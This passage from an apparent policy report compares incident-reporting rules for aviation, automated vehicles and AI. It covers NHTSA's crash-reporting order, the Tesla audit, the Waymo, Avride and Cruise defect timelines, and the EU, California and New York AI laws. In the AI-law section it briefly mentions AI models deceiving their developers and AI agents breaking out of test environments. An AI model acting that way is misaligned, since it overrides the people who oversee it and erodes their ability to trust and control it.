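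AI engineers' lack of licences matters because the main incentive to report to ASRS depends on licensing. The FAA can offer pilots protection from suspension only because it can suspend their licences. An AI engineer who reports a mistake is more likely to worry about her employer or a lawsuit, and an agency such as NASA could not protect her from either. A legislature would have to create that protection.

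An independent investigator is easier to copy, but it needs staff and money. The NTSB had 416 staff and a budget of $145 million in 2025, according to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, and it covers railways, ships and pipelines as well as aircraft. Congress separated it from the transport department in 1974 because an accident may expose failings in the department's own work. In its door plug report, for example, the board named the FAA's poor oversight as a contributing cause. Bloomberg Law's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports a similar criticism of government agencies over the 2025 collision. An AI regulator that investigated its own cases would find it harder to reach such conclusions.

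Even a well-funded investigator would struggle to keep up with AI releases. If an aircraft design flies for 25 years and the remedy comes with a final report after 12 months, 96% of the harm is still avoidable under the steady-use formula. With 57 days between versions, the average for Claude Opus, the same report would come about six versions too late. If the remedy came with a preliminary report after 30 days, 47% of the harm would still be avoidable. Aviation's faster steps (immediate notice, preserved records, urgent recommendations and orders that take effect on receipt) are therefore more useful to copy for AI than its final reports. A late report could still help with faults that persist from one version to the next.

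Supporters of near-miss reporting can reply that it needs less infrastructure than accident investigation. A confidential channel needs people who notice problems and someone they trust to receive the reports. NASA says that US healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have developed reporting systems following its example. None of these fields has aviation's combination of recorders, licensed crews and an independent investigator. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems could serve different groups, such as AI companies' employees and businesses further down the supply chain. Some proposals would require AI developers to report near misses, although the US road regulator has declined to collect near-miss reports for automated vehicles.

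This reply is a persuasive case for starting a channel but a less persuasive one that the channel would work well. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents. AI companies would also have to decide what counts as a near miss. A pilot who almost hits another plane knows it, but when an automated filter blocks a dangerous answer, the block may be routine or may have caught the one attempt in ten that the filter usually misses. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and the filter blocks one in 100,000, it will record 30,000 blocks a month, about three times as many events as ASRS receives. Software would have to count the routine blocks, as airlines do with recorder data, so that human analysts could read the reports of events that no filter was designed to detect.

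## Mandatory crash reports for automated driving

Automated cars meet more of aviation's conditions than chatbots do, because their sensors often record crashes and fairly few companies build the software. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has also required those companies to report crashes within days.

Before its 2021 order requiring crash reports, NHTSA had few ways to learn quickly of crashes involving automated driving, and the information it received varied by manufacturer, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Its national file of fatal crashes helped little because police seldom record whether software was driving. On 28 June 2021, the agency asked the White House budget office for emergency clearance to collect reports (NHTSA's *Emergency Clearance Request*, 2021). It served the order on 108 companies the next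 day, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

In its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), NHTSA justified the order by arguing that the search for safety defects should not wait for injuries or deaths, but companies do not have to report until a crash has happened.

### Who must report, and what

The order named 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They include carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and robotaxi operators. Drivers and independent dealers do not have to report, and neither does a new company until NHTSA adds it to the list.

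The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. The order covers automated driving systems (ADS), which drive by themselves within set conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance (Level 2 ADAS), which a human must supervise. It covers a prototype ADS even if a safety driver sits at the wheel.

A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Without this margin, a company could treat its system as off if the system had handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. A driver's attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if it failed. A crash can be reportable even if the automated car hits nothing. If the car brakes suddenly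 and the driver behind swerves into a wall, the crash is reportable as long as someone alleges that the braking contributed.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 ADAS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
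| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

The rules are stricter for ADS because the software does all the driving, but they still leave out some minor crashes. If another driver dents a parked robotaxi and causes $600 of damage, the robotaxi company doesn't have to report it.

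*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) describes the 2021 order as also covering Level 2 crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. Towing alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable, so a fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 would not by itself show that the systems had become safer.

### From one day to five

In 2021, companies had one calendar day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA later gave them five days for some of these, and the third amendment abolished the one-day deadline altogether. If the remedy has to wait for the report, then under the steady-use formula, four extra days allow 4.4% (4 ÷ 90) of the avoidable harm from a software version that lasts 90 days.

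The third amendment also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. This saves paperwork, but NHTSA can no longer tell from the filings whether a company that reports nothing checked for crashes and found none or did not check.

The monthly deadline allows a much longer delay than the five-day one. If a company learns of a minor ADS crash on 1 January, its report is due on 15 February, 45 days later. A monthly deadline that falls on a weekend or federal holiday moves to the next business day, but a five-day deadline doesn't. For example, 15 January 2028 is a Saturday and the following Monday is a holiday, so a company that learns of a minor crash on 1 December 2027 will have until 18 January, or 48 days.

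NHTSA then publishes the reports in monthly files, which can add about another month.

| Deadline | Longest lawful wait from notice to NHTSA | With up to 31 days until the next public file |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day | 5 days | 36 days |
| Monthly | 45 days | 76 days |
| Monthly, extended by a holiday weekend | 48 days | 79 days |

These totals leave out the time NHTSA needs to prepare each file. Updates to five-day reports also follow the monthly timetable. If a pedestrian dies after the company has reported her injury, the company can lawfully wait up to 45 days after learning of her death to tell NHTSA, or 48 days with a holiday weekend.

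Outsiders can't check whether companies meet the five-day deadline, because the public files give only the month and year of each date. A crash on 2 March that was reported on 30 March looks the same as one reported the same day. Delays are visible only when they run into another month, and even then the company may have met the deadline if it learned of the crash late.

### When the clock starts

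The order's deadlines, like the 15-day deadline for drug companies, start only when the company has notice of the harm. Notice can come from any source and in any form, such as a signal from the car, a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report the crash even if it disagrees with the information. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, so it accepts that some will be incomplete or wrong. The company must pass on important new information that it receives later, but it doesn't have to look for it.

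A robotaxi company such as Waymo can learn of a crash almost immediately, because it operates the cars and they carry many sensors. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and some can't send their makers much data. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner reports it. Even then, the manufacturer may have no evidence that the system was on unless the owner mentions it.

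Suppose a robotaxi and a privately owned Level 2 car each injure someone on 1 June. The robotaxi company gets an alert the same day and reports the crash on 6 June. The Level 2 car sends no data, so its maker learns of the crash from a lawyer's letter on 1 October and reports it on 6 October. NHTSA hears about the first crash after five days and the second after 127, though both companies met their deadlines. If the lawyer never writes, the carmaker doesn't learn of the crash and so doesn't report it.

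First reports also seem less complete for Level 2 than for ADS. NHTSA expects companies to update 9% of their five-day reports for Level 2 and 4% of those for ADS.

Under the notice rule, a manufacturer with better data has to report more crashes. According to Lambert, Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. NHTSA expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year from 43 companies. If Tesla's share stays at 85%, it will file about 3,150 of them and the other 42 companies will average 13 each. Some of those companies may have safe systems or few users, but others may not know about their crashes. A manufacturer worried about its reputation therefore has a reason not to improve its crash data, although it would then lack information it needs to fix its software.

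### The audit of Tesla

Companies that collect a lot of data can still report crashes late. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports that the company had filed several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports. Most covered crashes that Tesla had to report within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

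Whether Tesla broke the order depends on when it had notice of each crash. If a car sent crash data in March but nobody at Tesla looked at it until September, the reporting period seems to have started in March under the broad definition of notice. If a faulty part stopped the car from sending anything, the period may not have started until Tesla heard about the crash some other way.

In a letter of 25 September, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it had received allegations of crashes that customers had reported to the company but that the company might not have passed on. It asked for a list of any such crashes. A revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on 10 October, dropped that request and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints that its own data do not support.

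In the October letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla when it first received notice of each crash it had reported late, and requested a history of system outages and details of communication faults in the cars. NHTSA understood that Tesla had gone back through older data after realising that some sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and it asked whether that review was complete. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash described in a newspaper article about four deaths.

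The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If each of the 123 reports were a separate violation, Tesla would reach that limit once the reports were an average of 41 days late.

Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asks NHTSA to keep the marked material secret permanently, on the grounds that it would show competitors how Tesla's software works and how the company finds and investigates incidents. That letter appears to be the latest public document in the audit, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026, so the public still doesn't know how much of the delay came before Tesla had notice.

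On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a Level 2 system despite its name, was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla reported the crash 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. That delay was slightly longer than the 197 days for the invented patient's liver damage. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began work the day after the report on an update to the software that detects when glare, dust or other conditions have impaired the cameras. The timing suggests that whatever led Tesla to file the report also led it to start on the update. If so, an earlier discovery could have brought the update forward by months.

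Tesla found in its own analysis that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. One of those nine, which NHTSA considered important enough to investigate, is also on the list of 123 late reports. NHTSA believes there may be other crashes it never heard about, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently.

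Late reporting accounts for only part of the delay in this case. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024, according to PBS News' *NTSB investigating why Tesla is slow in reporting crashes involving self-driving technology* (the headline names the wrong agency). NHTSA began a fuller engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, 841 days after the fatal crash. If Tesla had reported the crash on the day it happened and NHTSA had worked at the same speed, the analysis would still have begun 629 days after the crash. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

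### NHTSA's replies to its critics

In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on a plan to keep collecting reports for another three years. It received 14 comments, four from one person. Most supported the extension but wanted changes. For example, *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* (Marsh, 2026) recommended standard definitions, categories and metrics. Another commenter wanted NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports altogether. NHTSA refused, saying those reports had informed numerous investigations, and in May it announced that it would leave the order unchanged.

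Some commenters wanted the order to cover near misses, as aviation's confidential reporting does. NHTSA objects to the extra work. It estimates that each crash report takes two hours to prepare and that all the reports together take 19,208 hours a year. If companies also had to report ten near misses for each of the 5,425 ADS crashes expected in a year, at two hours per report, the additional reports would take 108,500 hours.

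That is a good argument against detailed reports on every near miss, but a weaker one against automatic counts of events such as emergency braking. NHTSA can also learn about dangerous driving that does not end in a crash from other sources, such as a driver's complaint that the car ran a red light. When it investigated whether FSD was breaking traffic laws, NHTSA cited 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports filed under the order.

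Other commenters wanted someone independent to verify the reports. The Tesla audit supports their case, since a company that misses crashes in its own data can't report them accurately. NHTSA replied that verification would add to the burden and delay important information. It also said it looks for missing reports by comparing the ones it receives with police reports, news stories and complaints. The delay is a good reason not to require verification before filing, but an auditor could check a sample of company records afterwards. NHTSA's own checks are also less likely to find a crash if nobody outside the company knows that the software was on.

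The public can't easily help with this checking because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the description in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. NHTSA can read the full reports, but without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether a crash involved the current software or one Tesla had already replaced.

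Journalists have worked around some of these gaps. Lambert matches the unredacted details, such as the city, car model and time, with local news stories about fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more cases that an investigation identified from the redacted records. This method is slow and works best for crashes serious enough to make the news.

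The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked for five business days to report a crash instead of five calendar days. If a company learns of a crash on the Friday before a holiday weekend, its report is due on Wednesday, so it has two working days to file once the weekend ends. Under the Alliance's proposal, the report would be due the Monday after that, ten days after notice. NHTSA rejected the change, noting that companies can file early and add information later. Two working days should be enough for a form that takes two hours, especially since the company can leave out what it doesn't yet know.

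The order will expire on 24 April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, listed as RIN 2127-AM63. The budget office last approved the collection of these reports on 6 March 2023, for three years, and NHTSA is now asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests the approval has lapsed. Under US law, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number, so a gap could give a company grounds for refusing to report. As of early December 2026, neither the budget office's decision nor a proposed rule appears to be public.

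### Single crashes and crash rates

The reports are most useful for finding individual crashes to investigate. NHTSA listed seven of them among the evidence for its FSD visibility investigation and planned to examine six more recent ones. An investigator who reads that a car failed to slow down in bright sunlight can ask the manufacturer for its data without knowing how far the fleet has driven.

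Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, which companies don't have to report. Lambert reports that Tesla's monthly crash count keeps reaching new highs, but accepts that Tesla's systems probably drive more miles than any other carmaker's. The public files can't show whether the cars have become more dangerous or are only driving more miles with the systems on.

NHTSA declined to require mileage because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It can ask for mileage during an investigation, but by then it has chosen which company to investigate, and a rising crash rate might have helped it choose sooner. The extra work would probably be small, at least for ADS. If the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report ADS crashes each spent two hours a month reporting mileage, the total would be 1,608 hours a year, adding about 8% to the present burden.

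Mileage data alone would not make comparisons between Level 2 systems fair, because some manufacturers learn of a larger share of their crashes than others. Suppose two manufacturers' systems each drive 500 million miles. The first manufacturer's system has 100 reportable crashes, and the manufacturer learns of 90 through its data link. The second's has 200, but the manufacturer learns of only 20, from customers and lawyers. The second system would appear 4.5 times safer, although it crashes twice as often. Robotaxi companies learn of a much larger share of their crashes, so their crash rates per mile would be more reliable, as long as analysts also allowed for differences in roads and weather.

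## Robotaxi defects dated from first event to remedy

A robotaxi can drive dangerously for weeks without hitting anything, and that driving will not show up under a rule that requires only crash reports. In three cases, public records are detailed enough to trace a fault from the first event to the remedy. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025, Avride's changed lanes into other vehicles the following winter, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

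### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. As a result, the software sometimes judged that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on while the stop arm was still out.

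| Date | Event | Days since first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Faulty release, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September | −33 |
| 22 September | First known event | 0 |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault | 3 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a hotfix, an update outside its normal schedule | 38 |
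| 5 November | Waymo starts installing the hotfix | 44 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the hotfix | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles | 79 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate | 410 |

Waymo's engineers identified the fault at some point in October, while analysing an increase in the rate at which cars were passing buses. The detection latency was therefore between 9 and 38 days, and the response time was between 18 and 47 days. Both are very short by the standards of drug safety. Waymo owns every affected car and can update the software itself, so it didn't have to find owners or persuade them to visit a garage.

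The recall came 23 days after Waymo had finished the repair, so using the recall date to measure response time would make Waymo look slower than it was.

### A fault that caused no crashes

Waymo told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions. The Standing General Order requires companies to report only crashes, so Waymo could have complied with it without reporting the fault. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) opened the agency's investigation and lists no crashes and one incident, which NHTSA knew about from a media report.

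NHTSA moved faster when a Waymo car hit someone. On 23 January 2026, one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. The agency opened an investigation the day the report was filed, five days after the crash, compared with 25 days for the buses.

Yet some of the bus incidents were near misses in the ordinary sense. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin's school district, Austin ISD, described a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. A rule requiring companies to forward traffic citations would have covered this fault even if NHTSA still declined to collect near misses, and Waymo would have had 12 citations to send.

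Cameras on Austin's school buses, one of three channels that held evidence of the problem, may have recorded it first. They filmed 19 Waymo violations between 19 August and 14 November, so some could have come before Waymo's first known event (Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). Bus drivers had reported nothing, and the district noticed the violations only when it reviewed its footage after hearing about an incident in Atlanta (Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers, so 19 by one company would be easy to overlook (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

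Waymo's monitoring detected the event of 22 September, though the company recognised only later that it was the first of its kind. The Atlanta incident happened the same day and may be the same event. News coverage of it had reached NHTSA by 17 October. The agency had the district's count by 24 November, when its head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's full account followed on 10 December.

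NHTSA made good use of its earliest evidence, which was also its thinnest. It judged it highly likely that there had been other incidents, based on its contacts with Waymo and the roughly two million miles the company's cars were driving each week. To calculate a rate, the agency needed to know how often the cars met a stopped bus. It asked Waymo for this figure, and for an account of how the company had learned of each incident, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The answers were due on 20 January 2026, four months after the first known event.

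### Violations after the hotfix

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place, and the district counted five more violations after that. These violations are only weak evidence that the update didn't work, because the last one the district counted was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing it. The cars involved may still have had the old software.

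That explanation can't account for later violations. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes one on 1 December, when the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. Waymo tested its software with the district's buses that month, but by 14 January the total number of violations had risen to 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

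That is five violations in a little over eight weeks, compared with about 1.5 a week before. The Austin numbers are too small to show whether the hotfix helped. If schools were closed for three of those weeks over the winter holidays, the old rate would have produced about eight violations, and chance alone would give five or fewer about one time in five.

A violation after the hotfix could also have a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for an Austin bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The hotfix may have worked as Waymo intended that morning without stopping the car from passing the bus while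 children were boarding.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, but it keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

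A majority of incidents after the hotfix could mean several things, because the period after it is much longer than the one before. Suppose NHTSA found 100 incidents, 40 of them in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November and 60 afterwards. If the 60 were spread over the whole following year, the rate fell from 4.4 a week to 1.2, and the hotfix at least partly worked.

Waymo's reply raises the possibility that the hotfix achieved little and that some later change accounted for most of the improvement. If citations are a fair guide to incidents, and they stopped in March, then most of the 60 incidents happened within about 17 weeks of the hotfix. That would be 3.5 a week, only about a fifth lower than before. Yet when Waymo announced the recall, it said the November update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software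 recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). NHTSA presumably has the dates needed to settle this.

Citations may not accurately reflect how often violations occur, since they depend on someone filming the bus and checking the footage. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, but this suggests there were few incidents only if the district had a way to document them.

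### Avride's lane changes

NHTSA learned of crashes involving Avride's cars through the crash-reporting order. The company has offered robotaxi rides in Dallas since 3 December 2025, with a human operator in the driver's seat. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after receiving reports of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which had allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026).

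By then Avride had changed the software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company describes three updates, released between 5 January and 26 March, that limited when the cars could move sideways. It finished installing the last one on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened, so the investigation can't have prompted the repair, although the crashes may have.

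NHTSA's inquiry prompted the recall. The agency sent Avride detailed questions on 26 June, and Avride replied on 7 August after reviewing the crashes and its records of near misses and disengagements of the automated system. On 13 August, Avride's safety board decided the old fault warranted a recall. Avride dated its report 19 August, and NHTSA received it the next day, according to The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents. That was 115 days after Avride had finished the repair.

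The date of the repair is also uncertain. Avride's report covers all software before the 14 July release, which added a collision warning for the operator. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), the recall covers versions before the first of the three updates, in January. If the January date is right, any lane-change crashes on later versions need another explanation. If the cutoff was July instead, Avride was still running software covered by the recall while NHTSA investigated it.

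The recall also covers only sideways movements, not the cars' failure to slow for traffic ahead, which was one of the other behaviours NHTSA saw in the videos. Avride has said that its incidents per mile are falling, but an outsider would need the mileage to check this.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, reported its crash almost immediately. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

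The day after the crash, Cruise staff met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. In its suspension order, the department said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked for the full video, which it received on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

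Cruise disputed this account of the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had meant to play the whole video but had trouble with their internet connection. The staff already knew about the dragging and did not point it out. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, and in November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

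The reporting delay was therefore about one day for the crash and up to 11 days for the dragging, which was the most important fact. A tighter deadline could have shortened only the first delay. A rule requiring companies to send the complete video with each serious report would probably have revealed the dragging within days, without the delay that NHTSA fears would result from verifying reports first.

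### Where the time went

Days in the table are measured from Waymo's first known event, Avride's first crash reports in December 2025, and the Cruise crash. Avride's figures are ranges because the public documents do not give the day of its first report.

| Step | Waymo | Avride | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator opens an investigation or suspends permits | 25 days | 126–156 days | 22 days |
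| Every affected car has the main repair | 56 days | 117–147 days | Permits already suspended |
| NHTSA receives the recall | 79 days | 232–262 days | About five weeks |

NHTSA lost time in the Waymo case because no rule required anyone to report the bus incidents to it. In the Avride case, it received crash reports for months before opening an investigation, so faster reporting alone would have saved little time. The California regulator lacked the full video for half of its 22 days and spent the other half deciding what to do.

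An average of these figures would be misleading. The cases are public because regulators acted on them, and a fault that no one noticed would have left no dates to compare. All three companies also controlled their own fleets, so the cases probably understate the delays for cars sold to the public. Tesla took 212 days just to report one fatal crash involving a privately owned car.

### Proving that a repair worked

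Waymo finished installing the hotfix in every car 18 days after deciding on it. After another 354 days, NHTSA opened its query into whether the remedy was adequate.

Some of that wait was unavoidable, because it takes time to gather evidence that a fault is fixed. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week in Austin, there was about a 5% chance of seeing none in two school weeks, so two weeks without a violation would have been fairly good evidence that the hotfix had some effect. Showing that it had cut violations by 90% would have taken about 20 weeks without one, more than half a school year. A larger fleet or more cities with bus cameras would shorten the wait. But the violation on 1 December came two weeks after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, and the district made it public within days, so NHTSA could have started asking whether the remedy was adequate long before November 2026.

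A company can also reduce the danger before it has a repair by restricting where or when its cars drive. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. Waymo was more cautious with two later faults. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent remedy for the risk of its cars driving into floodwater. It also restricted freeway driving when its cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones on freeways. Restrictions like these reduce the company's business, but their effect is much easier to verify than a software update's, because Waymo cars can't pass a bus that is picking up children if none of them are on the road during the school run.

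## Reporting deadlines in AI law

Since 2021, companies that run automated cars in the United States have had to report crashes within days. Developers of general-purpose AI had no comparable duty in the EU until August 2025, or in California until January 2026, and their duties cover far fewer events. A robotaxi company must report a crash that causes more than $1,000 of damage, but an AI developer in California usually doesn't have to report an incident unless someone is hurt.

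Each law requires reports only of serious incidents and sets its own threshold for what counts as serious. The table compares the two separate reporting duties in the EU's AI Act with those under California's SB 53 (which calls such an event a "critical safety incident") and New York's RAISE Act.

| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
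|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | Developers of frontier models |
| Events covered | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code of practice | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Essentially the same as California |
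| What starts the clock | Provider becomes aware of the incident | Provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | Developer discovers the incident | Developer learns that an incident has occurred |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
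| Who sees the report | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or another public safety body for 24-hour reports | DIGIT, a new state office |
| Published figures | No date set | No date set | Anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2027 | Yearly report by the state office |
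| Start | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### Europe's two duties

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that companies providing these systems must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. A provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so the deadlines in the table are the latest permitted dates. It can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

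The two-day deadline also applies to breaches of EU law that harm people in several member countries. The deadline for reporting a death is ten days. The deadline for a failing power grid is perhaps shorter because officials who hear about it quickly can still limit the damage.

Companies can dispute what counts as a reportable incident because the Act leaves many of the terms in its definition vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers can also learn of an incident very late. If a hiring system unlawfully rejects older applicants, its provider may not find out until someone has compared thousands of decisions, so the 15-day reporting period could begin years after the first such rejection.

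These deadlines do not bind anyone yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. The Commission's draft guidance lists early warning among the duty's purposes, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), and regulators will not have that warning for at least another year.

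The reporting duty for general-purpose models is already in force. It applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines in days. OpenAI signed it in 2025, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Companies that follow the code send an initial report by the deadline, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The initial report matters most because the final one could easily arrive after the company has replaced the model.

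Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and companies face fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The unit in charge had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" and use its formal powers if that fails.

### State laws

California's SB 53 sets reporting deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes its definition of a critical safety incident as narrow. According to San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers weakened a provision on hacking so that companies have to report hacking only when it causes physical harm. Lawmakers also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

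The state's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027, and it may contain few incidents or none. Fischer and Presta report that, by the end of November 2026, no known case of AI agents breaking out of their test environments had clearly met the threshold. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing serious had happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that companies had not reported them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" (Mission Local).

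New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect at the beginning of 2027 and cut the main deadline to 72 hours for the events they cover. If an AI version lasts 57 days, the average gap between versions of Claude Opus, then under the steady-use formula 26% of the harm happens before the report with a 15-day wait, and 5% with a 72-hour wait.

New York's reporting rules cover roughly the same events as California's, so the shorter deadline makes no difference to incidents that companies don't have to report under either law. New York's original bill required reports even when there was only a potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press, but Fischer and Presta say the version that will take effect uses essentially California's definition.

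### Requests from Washington

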